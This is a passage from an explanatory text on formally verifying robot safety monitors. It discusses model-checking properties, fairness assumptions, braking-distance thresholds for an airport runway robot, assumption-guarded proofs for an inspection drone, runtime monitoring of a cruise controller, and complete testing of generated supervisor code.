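An EF check passes if at least one path leads to the state. Leslie Lamport argues in *Proving Possibility Properties* that this is never what people want from a system. For example, someone without an account could get money from a cash machine if a meteorite hit it, but a customer needs to know that the machine will pay out whenever they press the right buttons. Lamport still finds checking possibility useful for testing a model, because a model in which nobody can press the buttons must be wrong.

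A monitor is a partial exception, because the controller does the work. The airport, however, needs its lamps measured. Suppose that the runway robot is waiting (W), measuring (M) or finished (F):

- From W, it can keep waiting or start measuring.
- From M, it either finishes or returns to W because the monitor has stopped it.
- From F, it stays in F.

Every state has a path to F, so even AG EF F holds. AF F holds only if every run reaches F, so the result depends on which runs the checker includes. A *fairness assumption* excludes runs in which the robot or its environment postpones some action forever.

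| Runs considered | EF F | AF F | Run that never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | Holds | Fails | W, W, W, … |
| Runs that do not stay in W forever | Holds | Fails | W, M, W, M, … |
| As above, and a robot that keeps returning to M eventually finishes | Holds | Holds | None |

The last assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. It is reasonable if the monitor stops the robot only for passing pedestrians, but false if the same lamp triggers a stop on every attempt. How far the proof of AF F can be trusted therefore depends on the evidence that the stops are occasional.

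AF also sets no deadline. As Magnago describes, nuXmv can compute the minimum and maximum number of steps between two sets of states. From W to F, the minimum is two and the maximum is infinite. Steps in a SMOF model have no fixed duration, so the airport could not tell from even a finite maximum whether the robot would finish before the first morning flight.

### Margins that are too small or too large

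The model represents a threshold only as the boundary between two classes. For the prohibited zone, the classes are "far", "close" and "inside". The checker's verdict is the same whether "close" begins 1 metre or 20 metres from the zone.

The real robot is less forgiving. It measures lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second. Suppose the monitor takes half a second to detect the crossing and apply the brakes, the robot then slows by 1 metre per second every second, and its position reading may be wrong by 0.3 metres. The threshold has to cover three distances:

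- 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 metres before braking starts
- 1.4² / (2 × 1) = 0.98 metres while braking
- 0.3 metres for the sensor error

The total is just under 2 metres. If a row of lamps runs 5 metres from the zone, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | AG ¬cata | EF (far and moving) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | Holds | Holds | Can enter the zone by almost a metre |
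| 2 metres | Holds | Holds | Stops in time and can follow the lamps |
| 6 metres | Holds | Holds | Stops as it approaches the row of lamps |

With the 1-metre threshold, the proved rule is unsafe because the model assumes that a stop triggered at the boundary always comes in time. With the 6-metre threshold, the rule blocks work that the model counts as permitted. The robot can still move when it is far from the zone, but no lamp in this row is that far away.

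Omitting one part of the calculation, such as pedestrians' movement, can make the threshold much too short. For collisions, Sterela had to allow for pedestrians walking at 5 kilometres per hour. With the assumed figures, the robot takes 1.9 seconds to stop, during which a person walks about 2.6 metres, so the required threshold rises from 2 to 4.6 metres.

A threshold that depends on speed would block less, but the model would need to combine speed and distance, which adds states. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only about 0.7 metres to stop before the prohibited zone, including the sensor error. Whichever threshold the engineers choose, they should measure braking and reaction times under the worst permitted conditions and compare the robot's ordinary routes with the classes in the model.

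Those conditions can still change. If rain halved the braking rate, the robot with a 2-metre threshold could go almost a metre into the zone, even though its rules and proof were the same.

### Writing assumptions down

One way to make such conditions visible is to include them in the formula. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, use nuXmv to check statements of the form

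**assumptions ⇒ property**

Their example is a drone that has to inspect several points around electricity pylons. One property is that the drone lands only at a set location. To prove properties like this, they assume, among other things, that the drone starts on the ground at that location, that only the landing action brings its altitude to zero, and that it changes position only while flying and carrying out a movement.

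Another property, that the drone eventually visits every point, needs further assumptions: someone configures the mission and gives permission to start, nobody aborts it, and from some moment on nothing blocks the drone. Dinh and Holvoet found some of their assumptions by studying counterexamples, each of which showed a way for the drone to fail. An operator can read the list of assumptions and judge whether they match a real inspection.

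Assumptions that can never hold make a proof vacuous. The published formula for "never blocked" requires that from some moment on, the drone is always heading for a point, has visited fewer than three points, and gets closer at every step. Dinh and Holvoet checked one version of the model with distances as bounded integers. These distances cannot shrink forever, and there are only three points to visit, so no run can satisfy the formula as printed. An implication with this formula as its condition is therefore always true, and the check would pass even for a drone that never took off.

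The intended assumption was probably that the drone gets closer *whenever* it is heading for an unvisited point. An engineer can catch this kind of mistake by checking the property "false" under the same assumptions. If that check passes, the assumptions contradict each other or the model.

Bounded integers also make distances less precise. The other version of the model used real numbers, which are closer to the drone's measurements but give the model infinitely many states. nuXmv then searches for counterexamples up to a limited length and may miss a longer one.

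### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Written assumptions help only if someone notices when they stop being true. To address this, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, use one description of the environment to generate both the model for the checker and a monitor that watches the real environment. The description is a *trace expression*, a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur.

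They tested the method on a cruise-control program with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. A model that allows all 16 combinations makes no assumptions about the driver. They then added two, that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe:

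| Environment model | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of inputs | 4,906 | About 31 minutes |
| With the two assumptions | 1,677 | About 8 minutes |

In both models, the checker proved that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it no longer overrode the driver. The property failed in the first model, because a driver who kept accelerating in a dangerous situation would prevent the car from braking. It still held in the second model, whose assumptions exclude such a driver.

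In a simulator, a driver could make the modified car crash by accelerating in an unsafe situation. The monitor checks each event in turn against the trace expression. The expression did not allow the driver's acceleration at that point, so the monitor reported an error and the proof no longer covered the car from then on.

If the error occurs during testing, engineers can correct the assumptions and repeat the proof. After deployment, the system can hand control to a person or a fail-safe program. In this example, the warning comes only once the dangerous acceleration has begun, which may be too late to prevent a crash.

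A broken assumption is not always dangerous. A driver who briefly touches both pedals violates the expression but may cause no harm. If every such violation triggered an emergency stop, the monitor would itself cause unnecessary blocking. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to separate harmless violations from dangerous ones.

The monitor also can't detect violations that don't involve the events it receives. To protect the runway robot on a wet surface, a monitor would have to compare the measured braking rate with the rate used to calculate the threshold.

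### Testing whether the code follows the model

The rules also have to survive translation into a program. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, propose a method for this and illustrate it with the welding cell. They consider the program that generates the controller's code hard or even infeasible to verify, so they test its output instead:

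1. A probabilistic model checker helps select a controller that meets the safety requirements.
2. YAP, which also generated the cell's safety rules, turns the controller into a *reference*, a simple state machine that defines the correct output for every state and input. Its states record whether each hazard is inactive, active or mitigated.
3. YAP also translates the controller into C++ code.
4. An algorithm called the H-Method derives a set of tests from the reference.
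5. A test program runs them on the code and compares its outputs with those of the reference.

Real inputs such as distances have too many values to try one by one. The method therefore groups inputs that make the same conditions in the rules true and the others false. With the two conditions "a person is near" and "the welder is on", there are at most four groups. Each test is a sequence of groups, with one real input representing each.

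Gleirscher and Peleska call a test set *complete* if every faulty program fails at least one test and every program equivalent to the reference passes them all. This is a much stronger guarantee than the 100 runs in the digital twin could give. It depends on two conditions, which engineers check by analysing the source code:

- **The code has as many control states as the reference.** Suppose a programming error made the controller ignore the light barrier after a thousand stops. The code would need extra states to count the stops, and a finite set of shorter tests could miss the fault.
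- **The code uses the correct conditions.** Suppose the rule applies below 50 centimetres, but the code uses 40. A test at 30 centimetres would pass, although the controller would fail to react to a person at 45.

If both conditions hold, passing all the tests proves that the code and the reference respond identically to every sequence of inputs. The tests would then catch an error like the apparent swap of brake and arm lock on the LAAS-CNRS slide, as long as the reference came from the verified strategy and not from the slide.

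The testing tools can contain mistakes too. Gleirscher and Peleska suggest a separate safeguard for each:

| Possible mistake | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The reference differs from the verified controller | Compare the tests with runs of the original model |
| The theory behind the tests is wrong | Check its proof with a proof assistant |
| The test generator leaves out a case | Use an independent program to check that all required tests are present |
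| The test program overlooks wrong outputs | Introduce small faults into the code and confirm that the tests find every one that changes its behaviour |

The paper describes the method as work in progress and does not report how many tests the welding cell needs. The method also relies on the original model being correct. If a threshold in the model is too small or a rule blocks useful work, code with the same fault will pass the tests.
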